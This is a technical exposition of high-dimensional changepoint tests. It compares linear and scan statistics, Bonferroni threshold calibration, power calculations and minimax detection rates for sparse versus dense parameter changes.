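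In their simulations with 100 variables, a method that ignored correlation had almost the same power as theirs when correlation was weak. As correlation got stronger, accounting for it helped more in nearly all cases, especially when only one variable had changed. The main exception was when many positively correlated variables all shifted by a similar amount.

### What the selected subset means

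When the scan test signals a change, it also gives the subset T with the highest ratio, which is a useful place to start investigating. In Liu and colleagues' time-series simulations, for instance, only one of two groups of coefficients changed, and every parameter the scan selected came from that group.

However, T is the subset with the strongest evidence, which may differ from the set of parameters that changed. If an unchanged parameter has a correlation of r with a changed one, a test of the unchanged parameter alone picks up a fraction r² of the changed parameter's signal strength, or 81% for a correlation of 0.9. Even if the changed parameter has a signal strength of 25, which is enough to stand out clearly, noise will give the unchanged parameter the larger squared score about 13% of the time at a correlation of 0.9, and 36% of the time at 0.99.

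The size of T is also unreliable. Tveten and colleagues found that methods that account for correlation overestimated the number of affected variables more often than a method that ignored it, and that their own method often flagged every variable. The selected subset was also quite sensitive to how heavily they penalised larger subsets relative to the strength of the signal. They advise interpreting the subset with caution, and suggest repeating the search with only the penalty for sparse changes if a more accurate subset is needed.

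For diagnosis, Zhang and colleagues recommend using the inverse of the full information matrix to separate the parameters' changes, and plotting the resulting estimates over time alongside the overall statistic. These estimates are noisier. With two parameters and a correlation of 0.9, each estimate has a standard deviation 2.3 times as large as it would be if the other parameter were known to be unchanged, so the signal strength of 25 becomes a shift of only 2.2 standard deviations. Someone could therefore be certain that one of the two parameters changed and still be unsure which. This approach also requires computing the full inverse, which the scan test avoids.

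### Sparsity depends on the coordinates

Whether a change is sparse depends on how the model is parameterised. A model of monthly sales could have one parameter for each month's average. Another model could make identical predictions using January's average and the other eleven months' differences from January. If only January's average changes, one parameter changes in the first model and all twelve change in the second.

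The rewriting leaves the linear statistic unchanged, because its effects on S and V cancel, but it changes the scan statistic. Suppose one of 10,000 independent parameters changes with a signal strength of 25. The largest squared score from noise alone is typically about 16, so the change has a reasonable chance of standing out. If a rotation spreads the change evenly over all 10,000 coordinates, the total signal strength is still 25, but each coordinate shifts by only a twentieth of a standard deviation, and the scan has almost no chance of finding the change.

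Sorting can be made exact by whitening the data, which means transforming them so that the components become uncorrelated. But the sorted components are then mixtures of the original ones, so a change in one variable can appear in many of them. For this reason, Tveten and colleagues left whitening out of their comparison of how well methods identify the affected variables. Yet when one of 100 variables changed, whitening detected the change about as well as their own method, probably because their whitening transformation left most of the shift in the component where it began.

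## Combining the two tests with a Bonferroni correction

The combined test runs the linear test and the scan test on the same record and raises an alarm if either does. The operator splits the acceptable false alarm rate α into α_l for the linear test and α_s for the scan test, so that α_l + α_s = α. In their simulations, Liu and colleagues set α to 5% and give half to each test.

Each test gets half of the allowed false alarm rate, and that half has to cover every split the test searches. With 100 parameters, a threshold of 124 gives a 5% false alarm rate for a single split chosen in advance. In a record of 1,000 observations, the linear test checks 999 splits, so a threshold of 124 would raise an alarm for most records in which nothing had changed. A Bonferroni correction avoids this by dividing the allowed rate among all the comparisons.

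### Why the false alarm rate stays below α

The linear test's threshold, H_lin, is the value that a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α_l/n. The scan test has a threshold Hₚ for each subset size p, which a chi-squared variable with p degrees of freedom exceeds with probability

α_s / [C(d, p) × n × (p + 1)²]

Here C(d, p) is the number of subsets of p parameters out of d.

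The proof that these thresholds work uses the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The bound holds however the events depend on one another, which is essential here because every comparison uses the same data. Suppose that nothing has changed. Applied to the two tests, the bound gives

P(alarm) ≤ P(linear alarm) + P(scan alarm)

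The linear test raises an alarm if Rₙ(τ) exceeds H_lin for at least one of the n − 1 splits, so

P(linear alarm) ≤ Σ_τ P(Rₙ(τ) > H_lin) = (n − 1) × α_l/n < α_l

The scan test raises an alarm if the truncated statistic exceeds its threshold for at least one combination of a split τ, a size p and a subset T of that size:

P(scan alarm) ≤ Σ_τ Σₚ Σ_T P(Rₙ(τ, T) > Hₚ)

For each size there are (n − 1) × C(d, p) terms, all with the same probability. The number of subsets cancels, which leaves

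P(scan alarm) < α_s × (1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …)

The sum has one term, 1/(p + 1)², for each size. Even with infinitely many sizes, the sum would be only π²/6 − 1, or about 0.645, so the scan test's false alarm rate is below α_s. The two tests' false alarm rates therefore add up to less than α.

Without the factor (p + 1)², each size would use up all of α_s, and a search over ten sizes could have a false alarm rate of 10α_s. Any other weights that add up to at most 1 would work. Liu and colleagues prefer to give small subsets more than an equal share of α_s because this keeps the thresholds low for sparse changes. Enikeeva and Harchaoui (2019), in *High-Dimensional Change-Point Detection Under Sparse Alternatives*, the published version of their earlier paper, use 2p² instead of (p + 1)², which favours single parameters even more.

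The Bonferroni bound covers only the tests included in the correction. Enikeeva and Harchaoui also apply their tests to a simulated image of the sky, 100 by 100 pixels, in which each pixel has a spectrum of 3,600 values. They look for galaxies by comparing neighbouring pixels along rows and along columns. They run both tests in each direction, and each of the four resulting tests gets α/4. This limits the false alarm rate at one position to α, but the image has about 10,000 positions. The bound therefore allows up to about 500 false detections on average at α = 5%, and about ten at 0.1%, the strictest level they tried.

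### The thresholds in numbers

We can calculate the thresholds for both pairs of tests from the formulas, since neither pair comes with a printed table. The values below are for 100 parameters, 1,000 observations and α_l = α_s = 0.025.

| Test | Number of comparisons | Rate allowed for each | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 999 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 168 |
| Scan, 1 parameter | 99,900 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 29.3 |
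| Scan, 2 parameters | 4.9 million | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 42.6 |
| Scan, 4 parameters | 3.9 billion | 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 65.0 |
| Scan, 10 parameters | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 118 |

Sharing α between the two tests halves the rate for each from 5% to 2.5%, which raises the linear threshold only from 124 to 130. Allowing for the unknown changepoint raises it much further, to 168. The statistic averages 100 when nothing has changed, so a change needs a signal strength of about 68 to raise the average to the corrected threshold, compared with 24 for the uncorrected one.

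Thresholds grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which makes a search over 10¹⁶ of them possible. For the same reason, small reductions in the number hardly matter. If the test skips the first and last tenth of the record, 801 splits remain, and dividing α_l by 801 instead of 1,000 lowers the linear threshold by only 1.

The choice of weights has a similarly modest effect. Giving all ten sizes equal shares of α_s would raise the threshold for a single parameter from 29.3 to 31.1 and lower the threshold for ten from 118 to 113.

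Longer records easily make up for the correction. With 10,000 observations the linear threshold is about 178, only 10 higher, while a change of the same size at the same relative position has ten times the signal strength. Liu and colleagues prove that, for independent observations and a fixed change, the power of all three tests approaches 1 as the record grows. Their proof relies only on the thresholds growing more slowly than n.

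In ordinary double precision, 1 − 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ rounds to exactly 1, so a program cannot compute such an extreme quantile from the probability below it. Functions that work directly with the upper tail avoid this problem. Enikeeva and Harchaoui instead propose formulas based on an inequality: a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom exceeds k + 2√(kx) + 2x with probability at most e⁻ˣ. These formulas are easy to compute and always safe, but they give 186 for the linear test, 42 for one parameter and 145 for ten. The exact quantiles are all lower, so there is little reason to use the formulas when good software is available.

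### Why the correction is stricter than necessary

The sum in the union bound is the expected number of comparisons that exceed their thresholds. If exceedances come in groups, this number can be much larger than the probability of at least one. Twenty neighbouring splits that exceed the threshold together count twenty times in the sum but cause only one false alarm.

Neighbouring splits do behave this way, because they divide almost the same data. In the Gaussian case, Enikeeva and Harchaoui show that the scaled difference between the early and late averages of one component follows a normalised Brownian bridge. This is a random path tied down at both ends and then rescaled to have the same variance everywhere. The correlation between its values at two splits s < t is

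√[s(n − t) / (t(n − s))]

In a record of 1,000 observations, the correlation is 0.998 between splits 500 and 501, and 0.82 between splits 500 and 600. It falls faster near the ends, to 0.71 between splits 1 and 2, because adding a second observation to an average of only one can change it a lot.

For the linear test with 100 Gaussian means, a standard approximation that treats the record as continuous in time gives an actual false alarm rate of about 0.5% at the threshold of 168, a fifth of the 2.5% allowed. A threshold of about 159 would keep the rate within that limit and let the test detect changes with a signal strength about 9 lower.

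Enikeeva and Harchaoui use the correlation in their theory. They divide the record into blocks whose boundaries grow by a constant factor on a transformed time scale, and bound the largest value in each block. The number of blocks is proportional to log n, so their correction depends on log n, whereas Bonferroni's depends on n. Their threshold therefore grows more slowly, but its constants are large. With 100 parameters, 1,000 observations and α_l = 0.025, their formula gives a threshold of 217, compared with Bonferroni's 168, and it is lower than Bonferroni's only for records of more than a billion observations. In their simulations, they use the Bonferroni threshold for the linear test.

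Overlapping subsets make the scan test even more conservative. Two subsets of ten independent parameters with nine members in common have statistics with a correlation of 0.9, but the union bound adds their false alarm probabilities as if the two statistics never exceeded the threshold together. For 100 independent parameters, the ten largest statistics at a single split typically add up to about 43 when nothing has changed, far below the threshold of 118. The weights also leave some of α_s unused, because those for sizes 1 to 10 add up to 0.56. The union bound therefore limits the scan test's false alarm rate to 1.4% instead of 2.5%.

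Both tests can also raise a false alarm on the same record, and the bound again counts that record twice. In simulations, the overall false-alarm rate is lower than the allowed rate. Enikeeva and Harchaoui found about half the allowed rate in one set, even though they had set the scan thresholds by simulation.

### Whether the chi-squared distribution can be trusted

The proof assumes that the chi-squared distribution is exact. This is true for Gaussian means with known noise, so the false alarm bound holds in that case for any number of observations and at every split, including the first and last. For other models, the distribution is only approximate, and the correction relies on its far tail, where approximations are usually least accurate.

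Liu and colleagues' proof for general models adds up n − 1 approximate probabilities and assumes that their combined error vanishes as n grows. However, the theorem they rely on concerns one split at a time, at a fixed fraction of the record. The sum of n − 1 errors may not vanish even if each error does, so the proof needs the error at each split to be small compared with 1/n, which the theorem doesn't show.

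The gap matters in practice. Suppose a model has one parameter, the rate of an exponential distribution, and the data are 1,000 waiting times between equipment failures. With α_l = 0.025, the linear test allows each split a false alarm rate of 0.0025%, which gives a threshold of 17.8. For this model we can calculate the actual rates:

| Observations after the split | Actual false alarm rate at that split |
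|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0023% |
| 100 | 0.0062% |
| 1 | 0.54% |

The approximation is good in the middle of the record, but at the last split the actual false-alarm rate is more than 200 times what it should be. The statistic there depends almost entirely on the last waiting time, and a single wait more than five times the average is enough to trigger an alarm. The first split has the same problem, so these two splits account for about 1.1 of the 2.5 percentage points allowed for all 999 splits. Skipping a tenth of the record at each end removes the worst errors, but the rate at the outermost remaining splits is still about 2.5 times what it should be.

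In *To how many simultaneous hypothesis tests can normal, Student's t or bootstrap …*, Fan, Hall and Yao study the same difficulty in genetics, where researchers test thousands of genes with only a few measurements of each. They ask how many tests N a sample of size n can support when each test uses Student's t statistic, an average divided by its estimated standard error. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 10% across 10,000 tests, each test needs a rate of 10⁻⁵, and any error in that rate must be even smaller.

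Thresholds from the normal or Student's t distribution provably remain accurate if log N grows more slowly than the cube root of n. If log N grows in proportion to the cube root of n, they are accurate only if the average absolute skewness of the data shrinks to zero. Bootstrap thresholds allow log N to grow almost as fast as the square root of n, but the proof assumes bounded data.

These results are about growth rates and a different statistic, so they are only a rough guide to what the combined test can support. For 1,000 observations, the cube root of n is 10 and the square root is about 32. The linear test makes 999 comparisons, and the logarithm of that number is 6.9. The scan test makes about 1.9 × 10¹⁶ comparisons over sizes 1 to 10, and the logarithm is 37.5, which is larger than either root. With a million observations and the same 100 parameters, the scan test's logarithm rises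 only to 44, while the cube root rises to 100. The approximation should therefore become adequate as n grows, but 1,000 observations are probably too few for the larger subsets unless the scores are close to Gaussian.

Skewed scores are common in models of text. If a parameter is the probability of a word that makes up 1% of the text, its score is usually slightly negative and occasionally large and positive. Its skewness is about 10, compared with 2 for the waiting times. For such parameters, the union bound may not be conservative enough to offset the extra false alarms caused by errors in the tail. The sizes of both effects depend on the model, so the safest course is to simulate records without a change and count the alarms.

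### How to divide α between the tests

Liu and colleagues advise choosing α_l and α_s according to how likely a sparse change is. A poor choice does little harm as long as neither value is close to zero, because the thresholds depend on the logarithms of α_l and α_s.

In the earlier setting of 100 parameters and 1,000 observations, with an even division, the linear test detects a dense change with a signal strength of 69 half the time, and the scan test detects a change in one parameter with a signal strength of 29 half the time. Both rates count only the statistics at the true changepoint.

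| α_l | α_s | Linear threshold | Scan threshold, 1 parameter | Power, dense change | Power, sparse change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | 0.005 | 165 | 32.4 | 55% | 39% |
| 0.025 | 0.025 | 168 | 29.3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.005 | 0.045 | 175 | 28.1 | 37% | 54% |

Compared with an even split of the significance level, a nine-to-one split gains 4 or 5 percentage points of power if it favours the right test and loses 11 to 13 if it favours the wrong one. Fine-tuning the split therefore isn't worth much effort. If an operator believes the sparse change is three times as likely as the dense one, the best split is about 0.014 for the linear test and 0.036 for the scan test, but this raises the average chance of detection by less than one percentage point.

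Assigning the full 0.05 significance level to one test is much riskier. If α_l is 0.05 and α_s is zero, the chance of detecting the sparse change drops from 50% to about 3%. If α_s is 0.05 and α_l is zero, the chance of detecting the dense change, spread evenly over all 100 parameters, is below 1%. An even division has only about 5 percentage points less power than the right test alone, and it protects against the other kind of change.

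The one good reason to set α_l to zero is that an ill-conditioned information matrix can make the linear statistic unstable, as in some of Liu and colleagues' time-series models. They suggest a small or zero α_l in that case. Zero is safer, because a small positive α_l only raises the threshold, and the unstable statistic may still exceed it.

The operator has to decide how to divide the allowed false alarm rate between the two tests before looking at the data. An operator who runs both tests at 5% and reports whichever raises an alarm has in effect set α_l and α_s to 0.05 each, which raises the bound on the overall false alarm rate to 10%.

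## Why sparse and dense changes favour different statistics

The power of the combined test depends on how far a real change raises each statistic above its threshold. The noise in the linear statistic grows with √d, while the penalty for the scan's search grows with p.

### What a small change does to each statistic

The power of both tests to detect a fixed change approaches 1 as the record grows, so such a change can't show which test is better. Liu and colleagues therefore also study a change that shrinks as the record grows, Δ = h/√n for some fixed vector h. Quadrupling the number of observations then halves the change and leaves the signal strength the same.

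The proof starts from a record with no change, where the late score S and the log-likelihood ratio of the model with the change to the model without it are approximately jointly Gaussian. Le Cam's third lemma then gives the distribution of S in a record that contains the change. The variance of S stays the same, and its mean moves from zero to its covariance with the log-likelihood ratio. That covariance is τ(n − τ)/n times I₀Δ, where I₀ is the Fisher information in one observation.

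The linear statistic at the true changepoint therefore approaches a noncentral chi-squared distribution. This is the distribution of a sum of d squared Gaussian variables, each with variance 1, whose means are no longer all zero. The sum of the squared means is

δ = [τ(n − τ)/n] ΔᵀI₀Δ

The signal strength δ measures the size of the change relative to the noise, whose scale is set by the Fisher information. The statistic has mean d + δ and variance 2d + 4δ.

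For a subset T, the truncated statistic has the same kind of limit, with one degree of freedom per member of T and signal strength

δ(T) = [τ(n − τ)/n] (I₀Δ)(T)ᵀ I₀(T)⁻¹ (I₀Δ)(T)

If T contains every parameter that changed, δ(T) equals δ. If T leaves out a changed parameter, δ(T) loses that parameter's contribution, except for any part captured by correlated parameters in T.

These limits hold under the same conditions as the chi-squared result for a record without a change, provided the observations are also independent. They describe the statistics at the true changepoint, not their maximum over all splits. Power calculated from them is slightly too low because a neighbouring split can also exceed the threshold.

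### Where the two requirements cross

When nothing has changed, the linear statistic at one split averages d with a standard deviation of √(2d). A change stands out if it adds several standard deviations, so the linear test needs a signal strength of order √d, however many parameters share the signal. In a model with a million parameters, a signal strength of 5,000 is 3.5 standard deviations. If all the parameters share it equally and the effective sample size is 250, each one has shifted by less than 0.5% of its noise level, which is too little to detect by examining parameters one at a time.

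For the scan statistic to detect a change, the signal strength must exceed the largest value that noise produces across all subsets. The upper tail of a chi-squared distribution falls roughly like e^(−x/2), so the largest of N such values is around 2 log N. There are C(d, p) subsets of size p, and the logarithm of that number lies between p log(d/p) and p log(d/p) + p. The scan therefore needs a signal strength of about 2p log(d/p) when p is much smaller than d. For three changed parameters among 10,000, this is about 49, well below the linear statistic's standard deviation of 141.

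To compare the two requirements for large models, Enikeeva and Harchaoui write p as d^(1−β), where a larger β means a sparser change. Ignoring logarithms, the requirement grows as d^(1−β) for the scan and as d^(1/2) for the linear test. The scan has the lower requirement when β exceeds 1/2, that is, when p is below √d.

The logarithm puts the actual crossing below p = √d. With 10,000 parameters, p log(d/p) reaches √d = 100 at about p = 15, and with a million parameters it reaches 1,000 at about p = 110. The constants in front of the two expressions also matter. The rule that a change is sparse below √d therefore gives only an order of magnitude for where the better test switches.

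### A worked comparison

We can calculate the power of both tests from the noncentral chi-squared distribution. The figures in this subsection are our own calculations, not results from Liu and colleagues or Enikeeva and Harchaoui. They assume 100 independent parameters, 1,000 observations and α_l = α_s = 0.025. With these settings, the Bonferroni thresholds are 168 for the linear test and 29.3 for a single parameter in the scan.

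Suppose that one parameter changes with a signal strength of 40, which is a shift of 0.4 noise standard deviations if the change comes halfway through the record. The parameter's scaled score is Gaussian with mean √40 = 6.3, and it exceeds its threshold of √29.3 = 5.4 82% of the time. The linear statistic has a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 19, so it exceeds its threshold of 168 only about 8% of the time.

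Now suppose all 100 parameters share a signal strength of 90 equally, so that each shifts by 0.06 noise standard deviations. The linear statistic averages 190 with a standard deviation of about 24 and exceeds its threshold 82% of the time. The change adds only 0.9 to the average of each squared score. The ten largest squared scores typically add up to about 75, far below the scan's threshold of 118 for ten parameters, and smaller subsets also fall well below their thresholds.

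| Change | Power of linear test | Power of scan test |
|---|---|---|
| Signal strength 40 in one parameter | 8% | 82% |
| Signal strength 90 across all 100 | 82% | below 1% |

The combined test detects each of these changes at least 82% of the time.

The calculation below gives the signal strength the scan needs for an even chance of detecting a change in p parameters, where p lies between these extremes. It includes only the subset that actually changed.

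| Changed parameters | Scan threshold | Signal strength for 50% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.3 | 29 |
| 2 | 42.6 | 42 |
| 3 | 54.3 | 52 |
| 4 | 65.0 | 62 |
| 5 | 75.0 | 71 |
| 10 | 118 | 109 |

The linear test requires a signal strength of 69 in every row, so the two tests' requirements cross between four and five changed parameters, although √d is 10. The true crossing is somewhat higher because the scan can also detect the change through other subsets. For example, if five parameters share a signal strength of 71 equally, there is a 23% chance that at least one of them exceeds the single-parameter threshold by itself. The Bonferroni correction also makes the true crossing higher, because it is especially conservative for the scan.

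The scan's advantage over the linear test grows quickly with the size of the model. When the number of parameters increases from 100 to 10,000, the signal strength required to detect a change in one parameter rises from 29 to 38 for the scan and from 69 to about 585 for the linear test.

### What Enikeeva and Harchaoui proved

A power calculation compares two particular tests, so it can't rule out a third test that beats both. Enikeeva and Harchaoui therefore look for the detection boundary, the signal strength below which no test works reliably and above which some test does. In their results, γ is the total error, a test's false alarm rate plus its worst-case miss rate.

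The theory starts with a simpler problem in which the analyst knows p and τ but not which parameters changed. The results describe the limit as d grows. The number of changed parameters must also grow, but become a vanishing share of d. The number of observations can stay fixed.

| | Total error is at most γ if signal strength is at least | No test has total error below γ if signal strength is below |
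|---|---|---|
| Dense change | 4√(log(2/γ)) × √d | √(2 log(1 + 4(1 − γ)²)) × √d |
| Sparse change | 2 × p log(d/p) | (2 − 1/β) × p log(d/p) |

The linear test achieves the upper bound for dense changes, and the scan test achieves the upper bound for sparse changes. The lower bounds hold for every possible test.

A standard argument for such bounds reproduces the constant for dense changes. Imagine that each of the d parameters shifts by the same amount, up or down according to a coin toss. The best test between this random change and no change uses the likelihood ratio L, which averages 1 when nothing has changed. Its total error is at least

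1 − ½√(E[L²] − 1)

Averaging over the coin tosses gives E[L²] of at most e^(δ²/2d). If δ is much smaller than √d, this is close to 1, so L hardly varies and the data contain almost no evidence of a change. Requiring the total error to be at least γ and solving for δ gives the lower bound in the table. A test that must work for every dense change must also work for these random ones, so the bound applies to its worst case too.

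With 10,000 parameters and a total error of 10%, the dense bounds are 170 and 692. For large d the linear statistic is nearly Gaussian, and a direct calculation gives a required signal strength of about 465. Both bounds are therefore loose, but they have the right order, √d.

For sparse changes, we can check the bounds against an exact answer that Ingster, and Donoho and Jin, found for a closely related problem. Xiang and Gao (2024), in *Sharp phase transitions in high-dimensional changepoint detection*, give the formula. It applies when the possible changepoint is known and every changed parameter shifts by at least a certain amount. Let μ² be the signal strength in each changed parameter. Detection becomes possible when μ² exceeds

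(2β − 1) log d for β between 1/2 and 3/4

2(1 − √(1 − β))² log d for β between 3/4 and 1

Multiplying by p gives the total signal strength. For 10,000 parameters, the formulas give these values:

| Changed parameters | Lower bound | Exact boundary | Upper bound for the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 19 | 34 |
| 10 | 46 | 46 | 138 |
| 40 | 73 | 73 | 442 |

All three columns come from limits as d grows, so they are only a guide for a model of this size. Enikeeva and Harchaoui's lower bound is exact for p down to d^(1/4), which for 10,000 parameters means changes in 10 to 100 of them. Their upper bound is far too high in this range.

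Part of the reason is that the upper bound assumes a scan over subsets of the true size p. A scan that also checks single parameters can do better. If p parameters each shift by μ, the largest of their scores is typically about μ + √(2 log p), while the largest score from noise is about √(2 log d). The largest changed score therefore exceeds the noise once μ is greater than √(2 log d) − √(2 log p), and squaring this difference gives the second formula above. In large models, checking one parameter at a time is therefore as good as any test when fewer than d^(1/4) parameters change by equal amounts, but better tests exist when between d^(1/4) and √d parameters change.

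In the harder problem, the analyst knows neither p nor τ. Enikeeva and Harchaoui also require log n to be small compared with p log(d/p), so the record can't be too long for the size of the model. Under these conditions, the scan's upper bound stays at 2p log(d/p) in the limit, even though the changepoint is unknown. The linear test's requirement becomes √2 × √(d log(d log n)), which grows faster than √d by a factor of √(log(d log n)).

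The worked comparison above doesn't satisfy these conditions, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. With one changed parameter, p log(d/p) is log 100 = 4.6, which is smaller than log 1,000 = 6.9. The power calculation is still correct because it uses the exact distribution for a given d and n.

### Their simulations

Enikeeva and Harchaoui compared the tests on simulated Gaussian data with 100 observations and a change after the 25th. In one experiment, ten components shifted by 0.6 noise standard deviations, up or down, while the total number of components ranged from 10 to 150. They repeated each setting 500 times and aimed for a 5% false alarm rate.

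The signal strength in this experiment is always 10 × 0.36 × 18.75 = 67.5. This is 15 standard deviations of the linear statistic with ten components, but only 3.9 with 150. The linear test had much higher power than the scan when the change was dense, while the scan did better when it was sparse. The two performed similarly near p = √d. Since p was 10, the change counted as sparse only when there were more than 100 components. Even with 150 components, p was close to the boundary of √d ≈ 12, so this experiment is better evidence about dense changes than about sparse ones.

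Their next experiment again used 100 components but covered a wider range of sparsity, with 3, 10 or 50 components changing by varying amounts. The scan test was clearly better when three components changed, and the linear test was clearly better when 50 did. In another simulation, with 100 observations of 1,000 components, the linear test was much weaker against sparse changes than it had been with 100 components, as the theory predicts. It outperformed the scan test when 900 of the 1,000 components changed.

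In these results, the crossing is near √d, higher than in our calculation with Bonferroni thresholds. This is probably because thresholds calibrated by simulation account for the overlap between subsets.

The description of the thresholds leaves some doubt about how the early experiments worked. Enikeeva and Harchaoui write that they calibrated the scan with a chi-squared quantile at level α/(2d), which corrects for the number of components but not for the number of subsets. For ten components out of 100, that quantile is about 33, while the ten largest squared scores typically add up to about 43 when nothing has changed, so a scan with this threshold would raise a false alarm on most records. The scan had low power for dense changes, so the actual thresholds were presumably higher. The ranking of the tests is therefore more reliable than the exact height of the curves.

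The theory in the 2013 version required a signal strength of at least 6.6 × p log(d/p) for the scan, but thresholds based on that constant performed badly in simulations. Enikeeva and Harchaoui found that replacing 6.6 with 2 gave much better results for different values of n and d. The 2019 version proves its upper bound with the constant 2.

### The exact rate

Enikeeva and Harchaoui's bounds leave open what happens near √d and how the boundary depends on the length of the record. Liu, Gao and Samworth answered both questions by finding how the smallest detectable signal strength grows for every combination of d, n and p, up to a constant factor:

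| Number of changed parameters | Signal strength needed, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| p ≥ √(d log log 8n) | √(d log log 8n) |
| p < √(d log log 8n) | p log(e × d log log(8n)/p²) + log log(8n) |

Mathematicians call this the minimax rate, because it describes the best possible performance on the worst case.

The length of the record enters only through log log 8n, which is 2.2 for 1,000 observations and 3.1 for a billion. Even in a single sequence, detecting a change at an unknown time requires a signal strength of order log log n. The growth is this slow because the statistics at neighbouring splits are strongly correlated. A test at a split near the changepoint still picks up much of the signal, so a procedure can skip most splits. For example, in a record of 1,000 observations with a change at 500, a test at split 400 picks up two thirds of the signal strength.

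Liu, Gao and Samworth's test uses this by comparing the first t observations with the last t, for t = 1, 2, 4 and so on. With 1,000 observations, t stops at 256, so the test makes nine comparisons instead of 999. For any changepoint τ in the first half of the record, one of these values of t lies between τ/2 and τ, and that comparison keeps at least a quarter of the signal strength. The same holds in the second half by symmetry. The number of comparisons grows with log n, and the correction for multiple comparisons grows with the logarithm of that number, so the rate includes a log log n term.

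#### Adding up only the large scores

For sparse changes, the test drops the components whose scaled differences are smaller in absolute value than a cut-off a. It squares the remaining differences, subtracts from each square the average that noise alone would produce above the cut-off, and adds up the results, so the sum averages zero when nothing has changed. The cut-off is higher for sparser changes, with a² proportional to the logarithm in the rate. For dense changes the cut-off is zero, and the test statistic becomes the sum of squares minus d.

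Our own example shows why this helps. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 independent parameters change, and each one's scaled score shifts by 2.5 at a split fixed in advance. The total signal strength is 312, which is 2.2 standard deviations of the linear statistic. A search over all subsets of 50 parameters would need a signal strength of more than 700 to have an even chance of detecting the change at a 2.5% false alarm rate.

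A cut-off of 2.5 removes some of the signal but much more of the noise. Only about 124 of the unchanged parameters remain, along with about half of the changed ones. The standard deviation of the sum falls from 141 to about 20, and the change now raises the sum's average by about 80, or 3.9 standard deviations.

The improvement also appears in the rates, where Liu, Gao and Samworth's sparse rate has log(d/p²) in place of the scan's log(d/p). If p is much smaller than √d, the two logarithms differ by less than a factor of 2. As p approaches √d, log(d/p²) falls towards zero, while log(d/p) falls only to half of log d. For a change in 1,000 of a million parameters, p log(d/p) is about 6,900. The corresponding expression in the sparse rate, which also depends on n, is about 1,800 when n is 1,000.

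The linear test also loses some power when τ is unknown, because its upper bound contains log(d log n) instead of log log n. This loss comes from the threshold rather than the statistic, so an operator can avoid most of it by simulating the statistic's distribution to set the threshold. No threshold fully corrects the scan's weakness near √d, where the evidence consists of many moderately large scores.

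Liu, Gao and Samworth also point out that Enikeeva and Harchaoui assume that the number of changed parameters grows and that the record isn't too long. Liu, Gao and Samworth's rate needs neither condition.

The best cut-off depends on p, which an operator doesn't know. Liu, Gao and Samworth therefore run the test for p = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the transition, along with the dense version, and raise an alarm if any of these tests does. This procedure achieves the same rate as a test designed with p known. It has the same structure as the combined test, but adds several levels of sparsity between the two extremes.

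A rate leaves the constant unspecified, so it isn't enough to choose a test for a particular model. Liu, Gao and Samworth determine the constant for dense changes in large models and narrow it to within a factor of √2 for sparse changes. With 100 parameters and 1,000 observations, the power calculations above are more informative.

#### Testing every cut-off at once

Xiang and Gao find the exact constant, but for extremely long records. They let log log n, where n is the record length, grow like a power of the number of parameters, d^a. With 100 parameters and a = 1/2, n would have more than 9,500 digits. They choose this regime so that searching over time adds about as much difficulty as searching over parameters. When a is close to zero, their boundary reduces to the one that Ingster, and Donoho and Jin, found without a changepoint search. For records of realistic length, not knowing when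 the change happened therefore matters much less than not knowing which parameters changed.

Xiang and Gao's test is more useful in practice than their regime. It uses a type of statistic that Berk and Jones introduced in 1979. For every cut-off, the test compares the number of parameters whose scores exceed it with the number expected from noise, then keeps the most surprising result. In the example with 50 changed parameters, noise would push about five of the 10,000 scores beyond 3.5, and the changed parameters would add about eight more. Xiang and Gao prove that such a test detects every change above the boundary, even when the sparsity and strength of the change are unknown.

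In *Analytically Calibrated Upper L-Statistics for High-Dimensional Mean Change-Point Testing*, Yan, Zhuang and Feng (2026) add up the largest squared differences at each split, keeping either a fixed number or a fixed proportion. For independent parameters, the sum of the k largest equals the scan's largest value over subsets of size k. But the paper approximates the distribution of that sum directly, so it doesn't need the scan's union bound over all the subsets.

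*High-dimensional sparsity-adaptive multiple change-point detection* (Maeng, Wang and Fryzlewicz, 2026) uses the older pairing of a pooled statistic with a maximum over single components. The method starts with short segments of data and repeatedly merges the most similar neighbours. It ranks each possible merge by both statistics and uses the worse of the two ranks, so evidence of either a dense or a sparse change delays the merge. This suits records with several changes of different kinds.

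An operator loses little by using the combined test if a change is likely to be either very sparse or very dense. A thresholded sum or a Berk–Jones test is most worth using when the number of changed parameters is somewhat below √d, so that many parameters change but none of them stands out.

### From Gaussian means to the gradients of a model

The rates above all apply to vectors of Gaussian measurements, mostly with independent components. A fitted model's scores resemble such measurements when n is large and d is fixed. In that setting, Liu and colleagues' noncentral limits justify the power comparison for any correctly specified model that meets their conditions, provided the Fisher information matrix is diagonal. When it is not diagonal, the linear test's power depends only on δ, but the scan's power also depends on which subsets it searches.

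The crossover at √d is harder to transfer to fitted models because it describes what happens as d grows, and nobody has proved that the Gaussian approximation remains good enough in that limit for these changepoint tests. Results on likelihood-ratio tests suggest caution. According to *On the Phase Transition of Wilk's Phenomenon* (2020), the chi-squared approximation may be reliable with 100 observations and up to five parameters, but it's unclear whether it still is with six to 20. The same paper cites an argument that, for a general class of likelihood-ratio tests that don't assume a particular distribution, the number of parameters probably has to grow more slowly than √n. With n = 1,000 observations, √n is about 32, so a model with 100 parameters is already large by this standard, though a score test may behave differently.

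The linear test's ability to detect weak, dense changes also depends on an accurate estimate of the noise. If the estimated information matrix V is 1% too small in every direction, a model with 100 parameters has its linear statistic raised by about 1, which is negligible next to the statistic's standard deviation of 14. With a million parameters, the same error raises the statistic by about 10,000, or seven standard deviations, and the test will raise a false alarm on nearly every record. A scan value of 40 would change by only 0.4. The operator of a large model therefore needs a much more accurate noise estimate to benefit from the √d rate.

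The scan is more vulnerable to skewed scores, and raising its threshold to allow for them reduces its advantage. In a large model, dense changes are therefore hard to detect when the assumed scale of the scores is wrong, and sparse changes are hard to detect when the assumed tails of the score distribution are wrong.

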